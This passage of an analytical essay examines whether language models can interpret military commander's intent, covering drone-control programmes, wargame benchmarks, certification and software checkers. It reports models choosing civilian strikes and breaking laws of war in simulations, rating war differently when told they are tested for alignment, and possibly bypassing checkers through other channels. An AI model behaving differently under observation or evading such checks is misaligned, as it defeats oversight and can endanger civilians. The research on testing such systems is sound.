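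One of those bids divides the work as this section has described. Applied Intuition would provide the operator's interface and Noda AI the software that controls the drones, with OpenAI's model between the operator and the drones. TechRadar's *The Pentagon wants swarms of voice-controlled AI drones*, citing Bloomberg, reports that SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI are also competing.

Keeping the model out of targeting limits what it may decide, but its errors can still affect where force is used. If it writes "Line Alpha" instead of "Line Bravo", the drones will react to a threat in the wrong place. This distinction will matter more in the later stages of the competition, which the Pentagon describes as running from sharing information about targets to "launch to termination". An order to strike has a target field, and the model would fill it in even though a person had chosen the target.

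The competition was supposed to take six months, but it was still under way on 19 November 2026, ten months after its launch, when the Pentagon announced that the programme had advanced. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that the results will become public only when the challenge ends. According to the trade publication ExecutiveGov, evaluators tested each entry live to see whether it reduced the operator's workload and could work with different vehicles. The announcement included no error rates, so the Orchestrator is evidence that the Pentagon wants such a translator, but not yet that one works.

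### What confirmation costs

Having the operator confirm the translation is the obvious protection against errors. Armies already do this when subordinates brief their orders back. Software can do the same by turning the structured fields back into a sentence. That sentence has to be generated from the fields alone, because one based on the operator's original words would sound right even when the fields were wrong.

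By a rough estimate, confirmation adds eight seconds to the 15-word order about Line Bravo. At an ordinary speaking pace of 150 words a minute, the order takes six seconds to say. If the model needs four seconds to translate it, the process takes ten seconds without confirmation. A six-second read-back and a two-second reply bring the total to 18. The delay doesn't matter for vehicles that will hold a position all afternoon. But a drone flying at 20 metres a second covers 160 metres in that time, so an operator redirecting it towards a moving vehicle may be tempted to skip the read-back.

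Checking whole plans takes much longer. If an officer spent two minutes on each of the ten plans in DASH-2, the review would take 20 minutes, longer than the 16 minutes the staff needed to write three plans themselves. Reviewing only the three most promising would take six minutes, which would again be faster than the staff. Subtle errors make review slower, because the officer has to know which sensor suits the weather, for example, to notice that the machine chose badly. *LLM-Enabled UAV Dispatch* therefore recommends that benchmarks measure the burden of approval on people, along with mission time and energy.

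Confirmation would still take little time compared with entering a plan by hand. An officer who dictated a plan in five minutes and checked the fields in ten would meet the 15-minute target that SHAKEN missed, though the dictation and checking times are guesses.

### What somebody still has to write

A language model can translate "take the bridge" into the right task, but the planner still needs data on which vehicles can climb the bank. Someone has to record each vehicle's speed, range, battery life and sensors, the limits of the operating area, and the rules of engagement, which state when troops may use force. In the system built by Solanki and colleagues, such rules might require two sensors to verify a vehicle before anyone engages it, or at least one guard at every gate. An order to send everything to the east gate would then still leave a guard at each of the others. But the software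 finds rules partly by counting the words they share with the order, so it could miss one that read "never leave an entrance unguarded".

For a narrow task, Takubo and colleagues had to define five regions around the target and 13 kinds of manoeuvre, each with permitted starting points, end points and durations. These combine into 466 valid sequences of two or three steps. Without these definitions, the large model rarely produced a flight that matched the command when asked to propose durations and positions directly. That comparison was somewhat harsh, because the model reached its answer-length limit on 45, 44 and 69 commands in the three sets. Giving it the definitions restored much of the performance, so general training did not replace the hand-written knowledge for this task.

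Language models may also help write the rules. Takubo and colleagues cite research that turns safety requirements written in English into mathematical constraints. The work then shifts from writing rules to checking them. Standing rules need stricter checking than a single order because a mistake in one affects every mission that relies on it.

The remaining work grows with the number of vehicle types and rules rather than the number of orders. If a fleet has 20 types and each needs 50 facts, that makes 1,000 entries. A team writing 10,000 axioms a year, the pace DARPA's knowledge engineers reached in the 1990s, would finish them in about five weeks. Manufacturers could supply many of the facts, and later operations could reuse them. Rules of engagement are fewer but change with the campaign, and a commander's staff and lawyers would have to approve each version.

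The commander's purpose fits this arrangement least well. The spacecraft operator can rank four aims (fuel, time, observation and safety margin), and the software scores observation by the time spent at a suitable distance from the target. An operator who wants to see whether a particular antenna has snapped off can say so in plain English, and the model may well interpret the request correctly, but the form has no field for it.

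## Do learned models cope with novelty, earn delegation and pass certification?

A commander's purpose is hard to fit into a form with fixed fields, but a language model can read it as ordinary prose, so software might be able to help when the plan breaks down, which is when intent matters most. To help, a model would have to stay within its orders in situations nobody had prepared it for, and satisfy the engineers who approve military systems.

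### An answer to every input

Suppose villagers gather on the bridge to stop the enemy from blowing it up. A rule-based program with no rule for civilians on a bridge can stop and call a person. A language model has no equivalent state, because it works by repeatedly calculating how likely each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far, and picking one. It can do this for any text, so it always produces something.

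This is both useful and dangerous. The model's training text probably included accounts of soldiers moving crowds, so it might suggest loudspeakers and a crossing upstream, even though no programmer specified either. It might also suggest warning shots, in equally fluent prose. If a model outputs "I don't know", that is because training made those words likely, not because a separate check found the situation unfamiliar.

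Rules can fail silently too, as when a friendly fighter with a broken transponder fits the rule for a hostile one. An engineer can find and read that rule afterwards, but with a language model the engineer has only the input, the output and the billions of numbers used to compute one from the other.

### Ten crises that no model had read about

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on mission analysis, the stage at which a staff works out what its problem is before anyone proposes a plan. Planning experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with a packet of ten to twelve documents, such as the initiating order, intelligence reports and the commander's guidance. None of this text was on the public internet, so the models could not have memorised it. Each model wrote briefs of up to 3,000 words, which another model marked against expert-written checklists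 with 1,257 items in all.

In one crisis, the United States declares a no-fly zone off Cuba to protect civilians. The staff must also prepare plans for regime change in case Washington asks for them, and must keep those plans separate from the protective operation so that it does not look like an invasion. This is intent at the level of purpose, and no single order in the packet spells out everything it implies.

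The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 per cent of the items right. Across the models, the pass rate for things a good brief should contain depended on how much the model had to work out for itself:

| What the item required | Passed |
|---|---|
| A fact stated in one document | 58% |
| A conclusion assembled from several facts | 49% |
| A judgement that appears in no document | 33% |

The models did fairly well at restating the higher commander's mission and intent (66 per cent) and worst at identifying what the commander would need to know before making later decisions (31 per cent). This pattern held for every model. Setting five of the models to reason for longer changed their scores only slightly, and not always for the better.

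A rough keyword sort of the marker's explanations attributed 60 per cent of the missed items to omissions and under 2 per cent to false statements, with 28 per cent unclassified. Claude Opus 5's brief on the Cuban crisis, for example, listed the regime's weaknesses in one section and called for publishing evidence of the killings in another. It never explained how protecting civilians would weaken the regime, which was the point of the commander's approach. An officer checking the brief sentence by sentence would have found little to correct, and would have noticed the gap only by doing the analysis the software was meant to spare them.

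In each brief, the models also made three to five of the errors that the experts had listed in advance, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact.

The 62 per cent cannot be compared with a human score, because no officers were asked to write briefs from the same packets. Four trained planners who marked a sample of the models' work split evenly on 26 of 190 verdicts, so some items are matters of opinion. The models also lost marks because of the word limit. The difference between their scores on stated facts and on inferred judgements is therefore firmer evidence than the overall score. Three of the four researchers work for Scale AI, which also sells planning software to the Pentagon.

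### Missing and contradictory reports

Real packets also have gaps. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) drew 136 scenarios from conflicts since 1945, removed the names, and scored the quality of nine models' decisions from 0 to 1. It then deleted sentences from the scenarios or replaced facts with conflicting reports from apparently credible sources.

The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.84 with full information and still scored 0.74 with 40 per cent of it missing, but fell to 0.52 with 60 per cent missing. Contradictions lowered the score more than missing information did, to 0.48 when 40 per cent of the facts conflicted.

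The size of the fall proves little by itself, because any reader would do worse with most of the facts missing and Li and colleagues tested no officers. The models' responses are more informative, and they did not reliably become more cautious or include requests for clarification. When the scenario left out terrain and civilians but kept troop numbers, the models often just compared the numbers. When two reports conflicted, they tended to pick one and ignore the other.

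Asking for more information is not always right either. In Shattuck and Woods's study, some of the company commanders who missed their superior's intent had refused to act until they knew more. But a model that silently picks one of several conflicting reports prevents the commander from deciding which to believe.

The three language models that graded the answers, using checklists written by military lawyers, were also among the nine under test. Claude Opus 4.6 was one of these graders, which could partly explain its lead.

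Small models did much worse. Li and colleagues ran three on a gaming laptop, as a stand-in for a computer in a vehicle. At full precision they scored between 0.17 and 0.22, took about half a minute per decision, and complied with the laws of war in only 31 to 39 per cent of the cases that tested compliance. Compressing the models to save memory cut compliance to between 8 and 15 per cent. They had at most about half as many parameters as the compact models that translated spacecraft commands, and larger ones may do better. But a vehicle most needs to interpret intent for itself when it has lost its radio link, and then it has to rely on whatever model it carries.

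### How models compare with officers

Comparisons between models and people mostly test something other than understanding of intent. *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026) compared four Brazilian Air Force analysts with a system that runs without an internet connection on a ten-question doctrine test. Three analysts answered every question correctly, while the fourth analyst and the system each got eight right. The system took about seven minutes, and the analysts averaged 26.5. This shows that software can look up doctrine quickly, which is useful, but a subordinate who knows doctrine can still misunderstand the commander's intent.

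The U.S. Air Force's DASH trials come closer. ClearanceJobs' *The Air Force's Fastest Combat Weapon Isn't a Jet, It's AI* (2026) quotes the service as saying that the plans should "align with the commander's intent". But the percentages the Air Force published, 97 for the best tool and 48 for people, measure whether a plan was viable and tactically valid, and such a plan can still serve the wrong purpose. The colonel in charge told Breaking Defense (2026) that his team saw no hallucinations, meaning invented facts, during DASH-3, which is encouraging but does not address omissions.

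The obvious experiment would be to repeat Shattuck and Woods's study with a model in the company commander's place, but no such study appears to have been published. The battalion commander would write an order, then judge the responses to two surprises without knowing which came from a machine. The study would need more than the original's 32 episodes, because at that size a score of 44 per cent has a margin of error of about 17 points either way, and only a large difference between the model and the officers would show.

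### Understanding an order and staying within it

Suppose the battalion must take the bridge by 0600 and stay west of phase line Alpha until then. A model might explain this order perfectly when asked. Two hours later, it might still be working towards the bridge but break the order by sending a platoon east of the line, because the easiest approach turns out to lie there.

These two abilities need different tests. In one kind, the model answers questions. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and Zhang, 2026) gave 21 commercial models 519 prompts based on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics regulations, and reported critical gaps. In the other kind, the model acts repeatedly and evaluators count how often it breaks a rule.

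Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran a test of the second kind. Six fictional nations, all controlled by the same model, went through a 14-turn air conflict. On each turn, a nation could choose up to three of 30 actions, from sending a message to bombing a hospital. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of three models:

| Model | Simulations with a strike on a civilian target | Civilian strikes per simulation |
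|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 20 of 30 | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o | About a third | 1.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 5 of 30 | 0.90 |

Strikes on civilian targets were a small share of all actions. Six nations with three actions on each of 14 turns could take up to 252 actions per simulation. Five of the 30 options were such strikes, so choosing at random would produce about 42 of them. Compared with that baseline, even Llama 3.1 mostly avoided them.

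However, the violations came in clusters. Gemini 2.5 chose about 27 civilian strikes, all in the same five simulations, and Llama 3.1 also averaged about five in each simulation that had any. One strike may have made the next more likely, since the nations were responding to one another. The expected civilian deaths per strike on a civilian or dual-use target, such as a railway station, also rose from about 17 in the first four turns to 28 in the last five. A short trial could therefore make a model look safer than it would be over a long operation.

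Drinkall tested no human players, and acknowledges that a menu in which half the actions were strikes may have encouraged aggression. All three models are also old by the standards of late 2026, but newer ones do not always stay within legal limits either. In Li and colleagues' test of nine models, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best record but still broke the laws of war in 8 per cent of the cases that tested compliance.

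Li and colleagues argue that models mostly break the law because they fail to notice that a legal limit applies, and seldom because they knowingly ignore it. Among the nine models they tested, those that identified more of the limits also obeyed more of them. But the models varied widely in ability, so the better ones may simply have been better at both. Having models reason step by step before answering raised compliance by about four percentage points on average, which fits their explanation. If they are right, writing a limit into a field that other software checks would prevent many violations, because the model would no longer have to notice it.

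### What armed forces delegate, and what suppliers allow

Public evidence mostly shows language models giving advice rather than making delegated decisions. Drinkall lists eight American defence programmes and contracts from 2024 and 2025 that involve such models or probably do. Thunderforge, for example, is meant to draft plans and test them in wargames for the Indo-Pacific and European commands, under human oversight. Contracts in June and July 2025 with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI covered more autonomous software for planning and other military work. However, contract announcements describe what companies will build and give few details of what a commander may let the software decide.

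Major General Robert Claude, who presented the DASH-2 results, told reporters that a human would have to be in the loop "for the foreseeable future" (Breaking Defense, 2025). In the Orchestrator competition, OpenAI's model would only translate commands. Any learned system that selects and engages targets by itself would also need senior review under Directive 3000.09.

Drinkall reports that OpenAI, Google and Meta have removed bans on military use from their policies, but the filters in suppliers' products can still be a practical obstacle. In the mission analysis test, the filter on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 cut off nine of its 50 briefs in mid-sentence without any message, including every brief on one crisis and four of the five on another.

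In Li and colleagues' test, GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18 per cent of the scenarios and Claude Opus 4.6 refused 8 per cent, but Claude's answers complied with the law more often. The large commercial models refused every scenario linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused any set in the former Soviet Union. Versions for military customers may have different filters, but a staff could not safely delegate part of its planning to a model that might refuse because of where the war was.

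### Why a learned model has no requirement trace

Under DO-178C, engineers are expected to trace each requirement to the code that meets it. If the requirement is a warning when fuel drops below 1,000 pounds, that code is the line comparing the fuel reading with 1,000. A neural network trained on fuel readings might give the same warnings, but no single weight in it represents 1,000 pounds. The threshold depends on all the weights together, and training could have set it at 990.

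*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes an earlier European report that describes the link between requirements and implementation in learned systems as "statistical rather than deterministic". Measuring how much of the code the tests have run doesn't help, because the program that runs a network is mostly a long series of multiplications. A few inputs can exercise nearly all of it and reveal almost nothing about how the network will handle the next one.

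Language models add another complication because they usually choose among likely words at random, so they can give different answers to the same question. Engineers can turn off most of this randomness, but they still cannot trace the model's behavior back to a requirement.

A deeper reason for the missing trace is that engineers mostly turn to learned models when they cannot write a full specification, because a model can learn from examples instead (*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, 2026). Forty years of work produced no complete specification of commander's intent, so an authority that insists on one will reject every system that handles intent, however well it works.

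The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has proposed a different kind of evidence. It wants developers to define the conditions in which a learned component will operate, show that the training data represent those conditions, estimate how well the model will do on new data, and demonstrate stable behaviour in rare cases. Researchers have shown that some learned components, such as one that recognises runway signs, can fit existing standards up to Level C, where a failure would be major but not hazardous. *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (2025) recommends continuous performance checks for such components. None of these methods yet covers a model that interprets orders for an armed vehicle.

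### Three thousand trials without a failure

When no trace is available, engineers can still measure how often the system fails. Suppose an authority wants 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials would be 0.999ⁿ. That chance drops below 5 per cent at 2,995 trials, so after about 3,000 trials without a failure the authority can reasonably rule out a rate that high. A single failure raises the number of trials needed to about 4,750. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the authority needs about 3 million trials without a failure.

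At one field trial a day, 3,000 trials would take more than eight years. Simulation is faster, but the calculation holds only if the trials are independent and come from the conditions in which the army will use the system.

According to the Air Force Test Center's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, two companies in DASH-2 each generated more than 6,000 solutions in an hour, but for only about 20 problems. Changing one algorithm would have raised one tool's share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to over 90, so a single fault caused at least two-thirds of its errors. If solutions to the same problem tend to succeed or fail together, the 6,000 are not independent tests and may be worth little more than 20 trials. Even 20 trials without a failure would show only that the failure rate was below about 14 per cent.

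The conditions of use are a harder problem, because testers cannot sample from a war that has not happened. Patriot's designers prepared for heavy missile attacks, but in 2003 its crews operated among many friendly aircraft. Three thousand trials simulating heavy missile attacks would have measured Patriot's performance precisely, but not under the conditions its crews faced.

The model must also behave in use as it did in the test. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to play a country's leader and rate from 0 to 100 how willing they were to start a war. He varied five facts, such as the chance of success and the number of civilian victims, and collected 12,800 answers. Half the prompts began with a sentence telling the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values. This sentence lowered the average rating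 from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's rating fell. The chance of success had the greatest effect on the answers of 17 models when the sentence was absent, while civilian victims had the greatest effect for 12 models when it was present.

The task was artificial, and Chupilkin does not claim the models were deceiving anyone. But the Pentagon's practice of keeping some test cases secret from developers would not solve this problem, because a secret case can still look like a test. Testers would have to make their trials look like ordinary use and repeat them whenever the supplier changed the model.

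### Something testable between the model and the vehicle

Restricting where a system may operate makes its operating conditions easier to sample. An authority could approve a driverless truck for paved roads in daylight and test it there. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* warns that such limits may not match those of the training data. A paved road under fresh snow, for example, is within the approved limits but may be missing from the training data. A monitor can compare camera images with the training data as well as check the truck's position on the map. Even with such a monitor, the approval covers only the tested conditions.

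For narrow functions, engineers can check every case instead of a sample. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) worked on two simplified systems that tell a pilot how to avoid another aircraft. A table already held the correct advice for every combination of positions and headings, but full-scale tables like this are too big for an aircraft's computer. The researchers trained a neural network to reproduce the table, ran it on every entry, and stored the correct answers for the entries it got wrong. In flight, the computer would check that short list first and use the network otherwise.

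The best networks got at least 97 per cent of the table's entries right, and adding a list correcting each network's errors brought this to 100 per cent. One system shrank almost a thousandfold. The guarantee covers only the states in the table, so those in between need a separate argument. A full-scale system could also have up to 10,000 times as many entries. The method requires someone to work out every correct answer beforehand, which would take an officer decades even for a much simplified river crossing.

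Learned models therefore look harder to approve than hand-written rules. Engineers cannot trace a learned model's behavior to requirements. They cannot check it completely, because nobody has the correct answers for intent, and they cannot test it on a sample of cases from the war in which it would be used. Hand-written planners had some of these problems too, but engineers could at least read their plans and rules.

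One reply is that the authority need not approve the model as if it were flight software. If the model only fills in fixed fields, as in the spacecraft and drone systems, engineers can trace and test the conventional checker and planner behind it with existing methods. In Hepworth and colleagues' story, the vehicle had to notify its commander before a detour of more than 5 per cent. A short program can enforce that rule, whatever the model does. This works only if the model can affect the vehicle solely through the checked fields. A model that can also send messages or run other programs might bypass the checker without breaking any of its rules.

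The remaining danger depends on how much the checker permits. If a supply truck can be sent only to one of 12 depots at one of three speeds, engineers can test all 36 possible orders, and the worst result of a misunderstanding is probably a late delivery. If an armed drone may strike any vehicle inside a ten-kilometre box, an order to hit the wrong vehicle inside it passes every check. The authority would need good statistics on the model's errors, or a person to confirm each target.

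A checker also cannot detect that something is missing unless there is a field for it. In the Cuban crisis, the software could have confirmed that each ship had a valid position and each patrol a time. But unless somebody had added a field for it, the order would not have recorded that the operation must not look like the start of an invasion, and the software would not have detected the omission.
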